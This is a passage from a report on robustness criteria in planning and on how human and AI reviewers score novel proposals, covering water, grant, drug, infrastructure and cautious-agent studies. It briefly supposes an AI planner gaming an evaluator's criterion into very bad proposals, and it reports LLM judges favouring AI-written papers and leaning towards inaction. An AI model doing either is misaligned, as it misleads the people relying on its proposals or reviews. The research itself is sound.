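In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues used a computer to search for plans that do well on such a criterion. One of their two cases is a proposed dam on the upper Adelaide River, near Darwin, where they wanted a rule for daily releases that would meet demand on as many days as possible without letting the reservoir run low. The other is Lake Como again, with nine futures and three goals.

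The researchers found candidate release rules in two ways. In the first, an optimiser looked for the best rules in each future separately, and the researchers then scored all of these rules for robustness. In the second, the optimiser searched directly for rules with the best robustness scores. The researchers repeated this for six criteria and two sets of futures, one for the 2030s, when the futures are still similar, and one for the 2080s, when they differ widely.

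The direct search usually did as well as the first method or better, and its advantage was clearest for the dam in the 2080s. It was not consistently better at Lake Como, where it improved results for two goals but made them noticeably worse for water users downstream. Huang and colleagues suggest that a few extreme futures may have influenced that search too much.

With undesirable deviations as the criterion, the direct search produced a release rule for the dam that failed to meet demand almost every day. The reservoir rarely ran low, and the results hardly varied between futures because supply was inadequate in all of them. With the mean-variance criterion, the direct search also produced much larger shortages than the first method did. These criteria reward predictability, and a town that gets too little water in every future has a predictable supply.

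This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a screen may mark plans down because their outcomes vary. The same criteria did much less harm under the first method, because every candidate had already performed well in at least one future. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using these criteria only to compare plans that an optimiser has found without them. They consider the worst case, the equal-weight mean and the Hurwicz rule suitable for direct searches.

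An AI planner that optimised its proposals against the evaluator's criterion would search directly for proposals that score well on it. A criterion that seems harmless when people apply it to a few sensible proposals could then lead to very bad ones.

### The price of robustness

A plan that works acceptably in many futures is rarely the best plan for any one of them. The performance it gives up in the expected future is called the price of robustness, after a 2004 paper of that name by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. Their method for optimisation problems with uncertain inputs lets the analyst choose how many inputs could go wrong at once. Protecting against more of them makes the solution safer but usually worsens its performance in the expected future.

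Choosing a robust plan can cost money whether that plan is the smaller or the larger one. If the town in the port example expects slow growth, in which the terminal would gain 20 million pounds, keeping the old port for safety costs it 20 million. If it expects flat trade but builds the terminal, the larger plan, because minimax regret selects it, that choice costs it 30 million.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, measured the price on a standard test problem. A town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake each year. Its industry and farms benefit from releasing more, but too much pollution will push the lake into a murky state from which it cannot recover on its own. If Xₜ is the pollution in year t, aₜ the town's release and Yₜ the natural inflow, then:

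Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aₜ + Yₜ + Xₜ^q/(1 + Xₜ^q) − bXₜ

The fraction is pollution that the lake bed recycles into the water, and bXₜ is what the lake flushes out. With the reference values q = 2 and b = 0.42, a lake that receives no more pollution will recover if X is below a tipping point of about 0.54. Above that, recycling outweighs flushing and X climbs to about 1.84. If b is 0.1, the lowest value that the researchers considered, the tipping point falls to about 0.10. A release that is safe under the reference values can therefore push the lake past its tipping point if b is lower, so a town that wants a robust plan has to pollute less than the reference values would allow.

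Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three ways of finding plans. The first optimises for the reference future only. The second optimises separately for the reference future and each of four difficult ones. The third optimises directly for robustness over a sample of 50 futures. They also compared three kinds of plan: a fixed schedule of releases, a rule that resets the release every ten years in response to the state of the lake, and a similar rule that resets it every year.

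To measure how much performance is lost by choosing robust plans, they scored each group of plans in the reference future. The score, called hypervolume, is higher when a group offers better combinations of the town's four goals: low pollution, a low risk of crossing the tipping point, high economic benefit and steady releases.

| Score in the reference future | Optimised for that future | Optimised for five futures | Optimised for robustness |
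|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.053 |
| Reset every ten years | 0.348 | 0.303 | 0.250 |
| Reset every year | 0.361 | 0.325 | 0.237 |

Bartholomew and Kwakkel conclude that adaptive plans did not reduce the loss in score from optimising for robustness. In one future, this loss was 81% for fixed schedules, but 28% for the ten-year adaptive rule and 34% for the yearly one. The pattern did not hold when they tested each kind of plan in four more futures. In two of these twelve comparisons, the robust plans had the highest score. In the other ten, they scored between about a fifth and 97% below the plans optimised for five futures.

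The figures probably exaggerate the loss from seeking robustness, because the score tends to favour larger groups of plans and the search for robustness found only 7 fixed schedules, compared with 90 for the reference future.

Ignoring robustness also led to plans that performed worse across a range of futures. The researchers retested every plan in 10,000 futures and counted how often it met a set target for each goal. They then pooled the plans of each kind and removed any that another plan beat overall. All 7 robust fixed schedules remained, compared with only 1 of the 90 that the first method had optimised for the reference future. Among the yearly rules, all 22 robust ones remained, compared with 6 of the 110 optimised for the reference future.

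Adaptive plans that adjusted releases every year scored more than three times as high for robustness as fixed schedules, whichever search method the researchers used. Yearly adjustment lets the town respond if the lake turns out to be fragile. Under the ten-year rule, the town could not correct a mistake for a decade, so the search favoured more cautious releases. These results support Collingridge's argument for decisions that people can correct, and they suggest that some of the caution in robust plans comes from the difficulty of changing them later.

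The choice of futures also affected how cautious the plans were. For the ten-year rule, the search over 50 sampled futures produced plans that polluted more and destroyed the lake more often in the final test than plans from the search that included four difficult futures. Bartholomew and Kwakkel generally recommend the second method as a compromise. It looks for plans that do very well in particular futures and tests their robustness afterwards, so it can find ambitious plans before the robustness test screens them.

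### Plans that nobody put on the list

All these results concern plans that analysts chose to model. Bartholomew and Kwakkel note that Robust Decision Making requires a list of promising options from the start, which is hard to compile when goals conflict. An optimiser can add many more options, but only by varying the quantities that analysts have given it. In the lake problem, it can choose any pattern of pollution releases, but it cannot add a treatment plant or a way to clean the lake, even though a polluted lake needs that kind of intervention to recover.

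The real cases have the same limitation. Farmers grow maize on most of the land that Lake Como irrigates, and switching to crops that need less water might relieve the conflict between irrigation and floods, but the 19 options change only the timing and size of releases from the lake. The Adelaide packages are more varied, and a desalination plant is a large investment, but they all add supply to the existing system. In the climate studies, the planner chooses how much to emit or how quickly to cut emissions. That can be a transformative decision, but the models include little about how societies would carry it out.

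The options compared often leave out current policy too. Those for Adelaide, Como and the Waas all came from optimisers, so we cannot tell from these studies whether a screen would have favoured the existing arrangement. The lake problem has no existing arrangement. DeCanio and colleagues did include doing nothing, but cutting no emissions for centuries is an extreme version of present policy. The Boston study began with the existing reservoirs, so it is closer to a test of the status-quo claim.

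Analysts may also drop some ambitious plans before applying any criterion, because the plans seem unrealistic, a client dislikes them or no model can represent them. Computing time also limits the search. In the lake problem, one search for robust fixed schedules took 15 million runs of a very simple model, compared with 500,000 for the reference future. With a slow and detailed model, a planning team can examine far fewer plans and futures. The published studies do not record which plans were dropped for these reasons.

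Even when a transformative plan is included in the model, its score may be unreliable. Drouet and colleagues had few damage estimates for warming above 3 °C, and their cost estimates came from existing models of the economy and its technologies. The evidence behind those estimates would not cover a plan that depended on a new source of energy or a large change in how people live. The model might give such a plan a low score because the plan is bad or because nothing like it has ever happened, and readers could not tell which from the score.

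## How human and AI reviewers treat novel proposals

In the water and climate studies, a computer applied each criterion to plans that analysts had already listed. In most organisations, reviewers decide which unusual proposals get money or further study. Researchers have measured how grant panels, companies and language models treat such proposals, but none of their studies tests robustness screening itself.

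If reviewers mark novel proposals down, they may be biased, meaning that they underrate proposals that would have done as well as the ones they chose. Alternatively, novel proposals may fail more often, in which case the lower scores are correct. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how all the proposals turned out, including the rejected ones, which are rarely carried out.

### An experiment with medical grants

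For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition for research on endocrine diseases at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10. The evaluators worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

A librarian labelled each proposal with about twelve keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles, and ranked the proposals by this share. Twelve keywords make 66 pairs, so a proposal with 33 unseen pairs would have a share of one half.

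Other things being equal, the most novel proposal would be expected to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, a gap of about one standard deviation of all the scores. Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, but the most novel fifth were penalized. The evaluators seem to have preferred proposals that were new but not too new, which fits the small-change claim better than the status-quo claim.

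The researchers randomly assigned evaluators to proposals but could not randomly assign novelty, so they adjusted for topic, the author's publication record and features such as the number of references. They could do this for 689 of the 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. Without adjustment, the penalty for novelty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Adding more controls generally made the penalty larger, which they took as a sign that unmeasured differences in quality were not producing it. A sceptic can reply that because the result depends so much on adjustment, it also depends on having chosen the right controls.

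Innovation Growth Lab's *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that lower perceived feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that experts misjudge ideas outside the framework they know. They argue that if novel proposals were simply riskier, evaluators should have disagreed about them more, but evaluators did not. They concede that they cannot rule out the second explanation, that novel proposals actually have lower expected results.

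The randomisation does support a firmer conclusion about expertise. Evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that close experts notice more flaws. A proposal may therefore face a stricter screen when the panel has more specialists in its field.

### Risky grants at the National Institutes of Health

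The largest study of risk in grant review uses records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) followed 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015, of which the agency renewed 45.2%. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, adjusting for characteristics of the scientist, institution and grant.

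| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Shortfall in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Publications that attract either very many citations or very few | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the new work but not the work it built on | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | The scientist moves away from earlier topics | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | No other funded scientist in the area combines the same topics | 4.0 points |

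Novel grants, by contrast, were more likely to be renewed, and the reward for novelty was about as large as the penalty for risk. This seems to contradict the medical school experiment, which also measured novelty by new pairs of keywords. But the evaluators in that experiment read anonymous ideas that nobody had tried, while the NIH panels judged scientists who had already won a grant and published novel work with it. The panels may have been rewarding novelty that had already succeeded.

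The measures of risk also rely on what each grant produced. In a revised abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as choosing a project whose outcomes are more widely spread or less well understood than those of the alternatives. This is close to what this report calls an ambitious plan. But a project that looked safe at the start and then failed would count as risky on the first measure, and a panel that declined to renew it would be reacting to that failure.

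Unlike most researchers, Azoulay and Greenblatt ask whether the penalty is excessive. They find that it is larger for new investigators, about whom panels know least, and, on two of the four measures, for more novel research. Among the grants the NIH renewed, the riskier ones led to more citations in patents, although on one measure this reversed after they adjusted for the scientist's earlier productivity. They take this as a sign that risky proposals were held to a higher standard.

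The patent evidence is suggestive, but renewed risky grants could earn more citations than renewed safe ones even if panels held both to the same bar. Suppose a panel correctly predicts how many patent citations each grant will earn and renews those with at least 10. If three safe grants will earn 8, 10 and 12 citations and three risky ones will earn 2, 10 and 30, the panel renews two of each. The renewed safe grants average 11 citations and the risky ones average 20. To test whether the bar differed, a researcher would need to compare the grants that only just won renewal, which are hard to identify without the panels' scores.

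The study also covers only scientists who had already won a first grant. In a Brookings proposal (2023), Azoulay suggested that the NIH use its application records to look for the same penalty at the first stage, and run randomised trials of changes to its review process.

Some researchers blame the way agencies combine scores. *Choose Your Moments*, a survey experiment with biomedical researchers, points out that agencies typically rank proposals by average score, and that novel ideas less often earn high ratings from everyone. For example, a proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 3 averages 7 and loses to one with three scores of 8. An average does not penalise disagreement as such, but a funder that can afford only the top sixth of proposals will rarely fund one that a reviewer dislikes. This explanation does not fit the medical school competition, where evaluators disagreed no more about the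 most novel proposals than about the others. But a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, using invented scenarios, found that reviewers' views of risk dominated their scores and were an important source of disagreement.

### Funding that tolerates early failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers of his renewal wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 the work won him a share of a Nobel Prize. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a more systematic comparison, which is needed because projects that fail as reviewers predicted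 seldom become well known.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds scientists instead of projects. Its appointments usually last five years, the first review is lenient, and a scientist who fails it gets two more years of funding. An NIH grant typically lasted three to five years, specified what the scientist would deliver, and was hard to renew after a failure. Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighted to resemble the HHMI group.

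HHMI scientists published 39% more articles, 96% more articles in the most-cited 1%, and 35% more flops, meaning articles that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. The share of top articles in their output therefore rose by roughly 41% (1.96/1.39), while the share of flops hardly changed (1.35/1.39). In this group, bolder research produced more successes without making a typical article more likely to flop, which is evidence against the view that reviewers are right to avoid it.

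However, HHMI selects scientists it expects to do exceptionally well and gives them generous budgets, and no statistical weighting can fully remove these advantages. Published articles also leave out projects that failed so badly nobody wrote them up. When the HHMI scientists applied for NIH grants between 2003 and 2008, panels scored their applications worse than the comparison group's. The panels may have been penalising risk, or the scientists may have put less work into applications they did not need.

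### Companies that judge one project at a time

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo argue that companies make two opposite mistakes because they treat each project as unique. Managers reject good gambles that would be safe when pooled, because they do not consider a project alongside all the others the company will undertake. They also believe overly optimistic forecasts because they do not look at how similar projects fared.

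Kahneman's own experience illustrates the second mistake. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, and its members estimated they would finish in 18 to 30 months. When he asked a colleague how long comparable teams had taken, the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

Timidity and inflated forecasts partly offset each other. If project teams inflate their forecasts, a demanding threshold may reject about the right number of proposals, and a company that became less timid without correcting its forecasts would approve more projects with inflated ones. The paper is mainly an argument that draws on psychological research, so it cannot show how large either mistake is in practice. Failure is common, though. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that executives manage more than 3,000 ideas for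 each commercial success.

Drug development provides better evidence, because regulators record which candidates succeed. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2022) measured how much each candidate's chemical structure differed from earlier ones. Novel candidates were less likely to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, so companies are right to expect more failures. But the novel candidates' patents had a higher market value.

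The researchers then looked at a law that extended Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, to prescription drugs. It made some companies richer than others, depending on which drugs they already sold. The companies that gained most then developed more novel candidates. More cash does not improve a molecule's chances, so if companies had been turning down novel candidates purely on merit, the windfall should not have changed their choices. Krieger and colleagues conclude that even large companies behave as if they were averse to risk. This is one of the few studies that can partly separate the two explanations, and it provides evidence that novel candidates fail more often and that companies are more reluctant to develop them than the failure rate alone would explain.

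### Very large projects that fall short

The strongest case for discounting ambitious proposals comes from public works. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, and his colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten exceeded their estimates. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The same group later found that new railways carried, on average, about half the passengers forecast.

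Together, these errors can reverse a decision. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost 100 million pounds and bring benefits of 200 million, and that benefits are proportional to passengers. If the railway costs 45% more and attracts half the expected passengers, it costs 145 million and brings benefits of 100 million. The expected gain of 100 million becomes a loss of 45 million. A reviewer who knew only the average record of such projects would be right to reject the proposal.

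The optimizer's curse predicts some of this, since governments tend to build the projects with the best estimates. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that error could not explain all of it and that promoters misrepresented costs to win approval. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, dispute the size of the overruns because they are measured from early estimates, made before engineers had decided what to build.

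The record does not show that size itself is the problem. In a further analysis of the same transport projects, percentage overruns grew with size for bridges and tunnels but not for roads or railways, and the risk of overruns was high for small projects too. A reviewer who relied on this record would not reject large plans but would correct their estimates by project type, a remedy similar to Smith and Winkler's.

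In 1967, after studying eleven development projects financed by the World Bank, the economist Albert Hirschman proposed the principle of the Hiding Hand. He argued that planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them, so failing to foresee the difficulties leads them to start worthwhile projects they would otherwise have refused. His best-known example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The bamboo forests that supplied it unexpectedly flowered and died, and the managers found other sources and ended up with a more varied supply than before.

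Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's idea in 2016 on 2,062 projects and rejected it. If it were right, benefits would usually exceed expectations by more than costs do, but they usually did not. Lavagnon Ika, a project management scholar, replied that Flyvbjerg had tested a straw man. The dispute is partly about what would count as a test, because an overrun measures how far a project departed from its forecast, while Hirschman asked whether the project was worth having. The Sydney Opera House cost about 102 million Australian dollars against an estimate of 7 million, but few people in Sydney now wish it had not been built.

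Neither side has data on rejected projects. Flyvbjerg's figures show that reviewers should distrust promoters' estimates, but they cannot show how many rejected projects would have been worth building despite an overrun.

### Language models as judges of new ideas

Some funders already use large language models to sort proposals. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes the procedure at La Caixa, a Spanish foundation. Models score the proposals, and two human experts quickly read the lowest-scoring ones. The foundation rejects a proposal without a full review only if both experts also judge it weak, so a model biased against novelty could not reject a proposal by itself.

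In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a test of how well models recognise novelty, using papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They used a model to condense each paper into a short research idea, and used the human reviewers' ratings to score its novelty from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). They kept only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed, which left 1,381 ideas, 277 of them for testing.

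*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) gave the test to six models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4. The models mostly answered 3 or 4. Five never correctly identified an idea at either end of the scale, and Gemini 3 Pro did so only occasionally. The six models' average errors were between 0.8 and 1.0 points. Giving every idea in the test set a 3 would have produced an average error of 0.86.

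An evaluator like this isn't biased against novelty in particular, since it also overrates ideas with nothing new in them, but it would be useless for picking out the few most original proposals. The models' written reasons were much better than their scores and often matched points that human reviewers had made. Schopf and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict the score from a model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. Across nine smaller open models, the classifier did 22% better on average than the best alternative method. It recognised some ideas at both extremes of novelty, but its best accuracy score for highly novel ideas was only about 25 out of 100.

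Other studies reach conflicting conclusions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares model and human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares models' ratings of research ideas with scientists' own. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) covers 1,441 papers from two conferences. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with those human authors had pursued, without knowing which was which.

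| Study | Models used as judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schopf and colleagues | Six Gemini, Claude and GPT models | Scores in the middle; both extremes missed |
| *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) | OpenAI and Claude models scored the best papers lower than people did; Gemini was generous, even to some rejected papers |
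| *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* | Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, o4-mini Deep Research | Scores in the upper middle; correlation with scientists never above 0.35 |
| *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* | GPT-5-mini | Weak papers overrated; closer to people on strong ones |
| *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* | Several language models | High novelty scores for AI-written questions; experts strongly disagreed |

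Part of the conflict could arise because models use too little of the scale. Suppose people score one paper 2 and another 9, and a model scores them 5 and 7. Researchers who test the model on weak papers will call it generous, and those who test it on outstanding ones will call it conservative. This does not explain the last result in the table, where experts said that many of the AI-written questions imitated the form of a research gap without being very original. The judges seem to have rewarded the phrasing of those questions.

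There is also evidence that models can be adequate judges. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's scores with experts' scores for ideas about language technology, on a scale from 1 to 10. The model's scores differed from an individual expert's by 1.70 points on average, and the experts' scores differed from each other's by 1.73. However, a judge who always scores ideas near the middle of the scale can also achieve a small average difference, so this result is weak evidence of how well models judge the most novel ideas.

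Nearly all of these studies treat human reviewers' opinions as correct, so a model that scores a novel idea lower than people do is counted as wrong even if the people were too enthusiastic. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) is more informative because it compares review scores with what happened to the papers afterwards. Scores from gpt-oss-120b correlated at 0.21 with later citations, compared with 0.14 for human reviewers' scores. The model's scores correlated at −0.21 with disruptiveness, the measure that Azoulay and Greenblatt also used, compared with −0.09 for the human scores.

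The model was therefore somewhat better at picking papers that others would cite and somewhat harsher on papers that broke with earlier work. All four correlations are weak, and they don't show whether the model was biased against disruption. If disruptive papers attracted fewer citations in that sample, a reviewer who predicted citations well would score them lower even without that bias.

### When AI systems write the proposals too

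An AI planner would submit its own ideas, and judges that overrate AI-written work could favour them over human proposals. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models gave higher scores to papers written by language models. When people compared 15 pairs of papers on the same topics, chosen because the models' scores differed most, they preferred the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the AI-written one in 33%. The models also gave persistently low scores to some human-written papers that expert reviewers had rated about 5 out of 10, including one that the conference had accepted.

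*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a much larger analysis that found a different cause. Across more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, differences in quality explained the models' apparent preference for AI-written papers. Reviews written entirely by AI had a narrow range of scores and were worse at separating good papers from bad ones. When reviewers cannot tell good work from bad, authors gain little from extra effort, so low-effort work that suits the reviewer spreads, whether a person or an AI wrote it. That would disadvantage ambitious proposals even if no reviewer disliked them.

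It is uncertain how far any of this applies to ideas from an AI planner. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) points out that the large tests of novelty judges have used ideas written by people, and that the few tests on AI-written ideas have been small.

A preference for inaction differs from a dislike of novelty, and the evidence on it comes from moral dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same dilemmas to Americans and to several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. An evaluator with this bias might answer "no" both when a council asks whether to build a new port terminal and when it asks whether to keep the old port.

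## Experiments with cautious AI agents

Nobody intended the lean towards inaction found in some language models, but researchers have also built caution into AI agents deliberately, by writing it into the objective that an agent optimises. An agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment to collect reward, a numerical score. Its strategy, called a policy in machine-learning papers, sets what it does in every situation.

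Cautious AI agents face a version of the planner's problem. Several models of the environment fit the evidence, just as a planner faces several possible futures, and the agent usually needs one strategy before anyone knows which model is right. Unlike a climate ministry, a researcher can run a cautious strategy and a bold one in the same simulated world and compare the results.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

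Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that uses maximin, but only over the models that its experience makes most probable. The agent gives each model a weight, which is the model's probability given everything that has happened so far. It takes the heaviest models in turn until their combined weight exceeds a figure β, which the designers set, and ignores the rest. It then follows the strategy p with the highest score on this measure:

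min V(p, m) over the models m that it kept

V(p, m) is the expected reward of strategy p if model m is right. The cut-off matters because, as Cohen and Hutter report, Gaskett found in 2003 that learning from the worst case without one did more harm than good.

In an invented example, an agent has three models and two strategies, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Model | Weight | Familiar strategy | New strategy |
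|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The new strategy has the higher expected value, at 0.76 against 0.5. With β at 0.85, the agent keeps models 1 and 2, scores the new strategy at 0.7 and adopts it. With β at 0.95, it must also keep model 3, which has a one in ten chance of being right, so the new strategy's score falls to 0.1 and the agent rejects it.

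On its own, this agent would never learn whether model 3 was right, because it would never use the new strategy. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, which may be a person or a strategy that people already trust. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would use the new strategy, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With β at 0.95, the mentor chooses about 15% of the time. If the mentor's trials go well, model 3 loses weight, and the agent adopts the new strategy once the combined weight of models 1 and 2 exceeds 0.95. Manski's school district would have lacked this kind of evidence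 under maximin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and hands over to the mentor less and less often. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. The designers fix a broad class of possible events, and for any event in that class they can set β so that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes it unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers do not have to describe the event, so the result covers kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

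The result applies equally to good and bad events. The first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as the first explosion of a new type of reactor, and this agent would leave both to its mentor, whom it consults less and less. It can still surpass the mentor by choosing better among things that have already happened. Cohen and Hutter write that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty", so the small-change claim is true of this agent by design. The agent is also a mathematical ideal. Calculating its weights is infeasible in general, and the proofs assume that the true environment is among its models.

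### Learning from a fixed record

Many systems learn only from past records, such as a hospital's files, and cannot try anything new while they learn. When data are sparse, these systems usually score each option by its estimate minus a margin of error. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 patients (60%) recovered on treatment A and four of five (80%) recovered on treatment B. Subtracting two standard errors leaves about 59% for A and 44% for B, so a pessimistic system selects A.

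The case for this rule takes one line. Write v for a treatment's true value, e for its estimate and c for its margin, and suppose that every true value lies within its margin. If the system selects treatment k, then for any other treatment j:

vₖ ≥ eₖ − cₖ ≥ eⱼ − cⱼ ≥ vⱼ − 2cⱼ

The system therefore loses at most twice j's margin by not selecting j. A's margin is about one percentage point, so the selected treatment is at most two points worse than A, even if the list contains a thousand treatments with tiny trials and spectacular results. A system that chose by raw estimates would probably pick one of those, an example of the optimizer's curse.

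B's margin is about 36 points, so the guarantee allows a very large loss compared with B. If B does cure 80% of patients, the system's cure rate is 20 points lower than it could be, and the system learns nothing because no new data are added to its record. It also cannot select a treatment that no doctor has used, because the record contains no estimate for it. Smith and Winkler's correction moves a noisy estimate towards what such treatments usually achieve, whereas this rule deliberately uses an estimate below the most likely value.

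### Agents that learn when to be careful

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) asked whether an agent could learn caution without being told which actions are safe. They trained agents on pictures of handwritten digits. The agents received a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 for naming it incorrectly. An eleventh action, which they describe as asking for help, always gave a reward of 0.25. They then showed the agents pictures of clothes and letters.

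The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward, each from a different random starting point. The networks' predictions are similar for familiar pictures and differ for strange ones. An ordinary agent optimises its strategy using one network. A cautious agent repeatedly draws a sample of networks and improves its strategy using the least favourable of them. The most cautious version uses the worst one in every 20.

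Every agent correctly named between 96% and 99% of new pictures of digits, and the most cautious one asked for help at most 2% of the time, so caution had almost no downside on familiar images. On pictures of clothes, an ordinary agent asked for help less than 2% of the time.

| How often the most cautious agent asked for help | Clothes | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Judged over all the pictures together | 29% | 6% |
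| Judged on each picture separately | 89% | 68% |

In the upper row, the worst case is the network that is least favourable on average over thousands of pictures, while in the lower row it is the least favourable network for each picture. The agent is much more cautious in the lower row, for the same reason that a government rejects more projects when it screens them one at a time. The letters it did guess at in that row were usually ones that resemble digits, such as o, s and z.

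In a second task, the agent could name a digit from 0 to 9, and the stakes rose with the digit. Naming 0 earned 1 if correct and lost 2/9 if wrong, while naming 9 earned 10 or lost 11/9. A blind guess loses 0.1 on average whichever digit is named, so the digits differ only in the spread of outcomes. On pictures of clothes, the cautious agents systematically named lower digits than the ordinary ones. This cleanly demonstrates the claim that worst-case rules penalize spread, although no digit is correct for a picture of clothing, so naming a lower digit also loses less.

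The third result concerns the amount of data. Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the agents on 1% of the digits. Making the agents more risk-averse did not make them ask for help, because the networks had too little data for their predictions to agree that asking reliably earns a reward. With 10% of the digits, risk aversion did make the agents ask for help, and the effect was even stronger than with the full set. A worst-case agent therefore needs evidence that an option is safe before it falls back on it, which fits the limits of the maximin theorem.

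The researchers also built a small driving game in which obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road in testing. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. Cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. The study set no correct reward for unfamiliar situations, so it measures how often agents took the careful option but not how much reward they gave up.

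### Worst case against regret

Researchers on planning under uncertainty have long criticized worst-case agents as too cautious. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) cites earlier work showing that worst-case strategies can perform poorly in most scenarios, and adopts minimax regret as a less conservative alternative.

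They also identify a source of timidity unrelated to the choice between payoffs and regret. Efficient worst-case methods usually let the future change at every step. Suppose a project has two stages. In one future, the first stage loses 10 and the second gains 30, and in the other future it is the reverse. The project gains 20 either way. A planner that assumes the worst at each stage separately combines the bad half of each future and expects a loss of 20, though neither future produces one. This error would hurt long, ambitious plans more than short ones because they have more stages.

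Rigter and colleagues' method holds the future fixed for several steps at a time, which takes more computation. They tested it on three kinds of problem: crossing a disaster area with swamps and obstacles in unknown places, steering an underwater glider through uncertain currents, and treating patients who respond differently to the same drugs. On each problem, the method with the largest regret scores 1, and lower scores are better.

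| Average regret score | Future may change at every step | Every two steps | Every three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster rescue | 0.576 | 0.340 | 0.297 |
| Underwater glider | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.504 |
| Medical treatment | 0.596 | 0.538 | 0.497 |

The advantage shrank on futures the planner had not seen. On 100 new ones, the three-step regret score rose to 0.348 for disaster rescue and 0.652 for the glider. The researchers scored every method on regret, which their own method minimises, so the results give little evidence of how much average reward a worst-case agent would have lost.

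Selecting for high regret can also waste opportunities. In unsupervised environment design, one program generates practice levels and an agent learns by playing them. If the generator looks for levels where the agent earns least, it tends to produce impossible ones, which teach nothing. Selecting for high regret instead avoids this, because even the best player does badly on impossible levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows where the regret approach fails.

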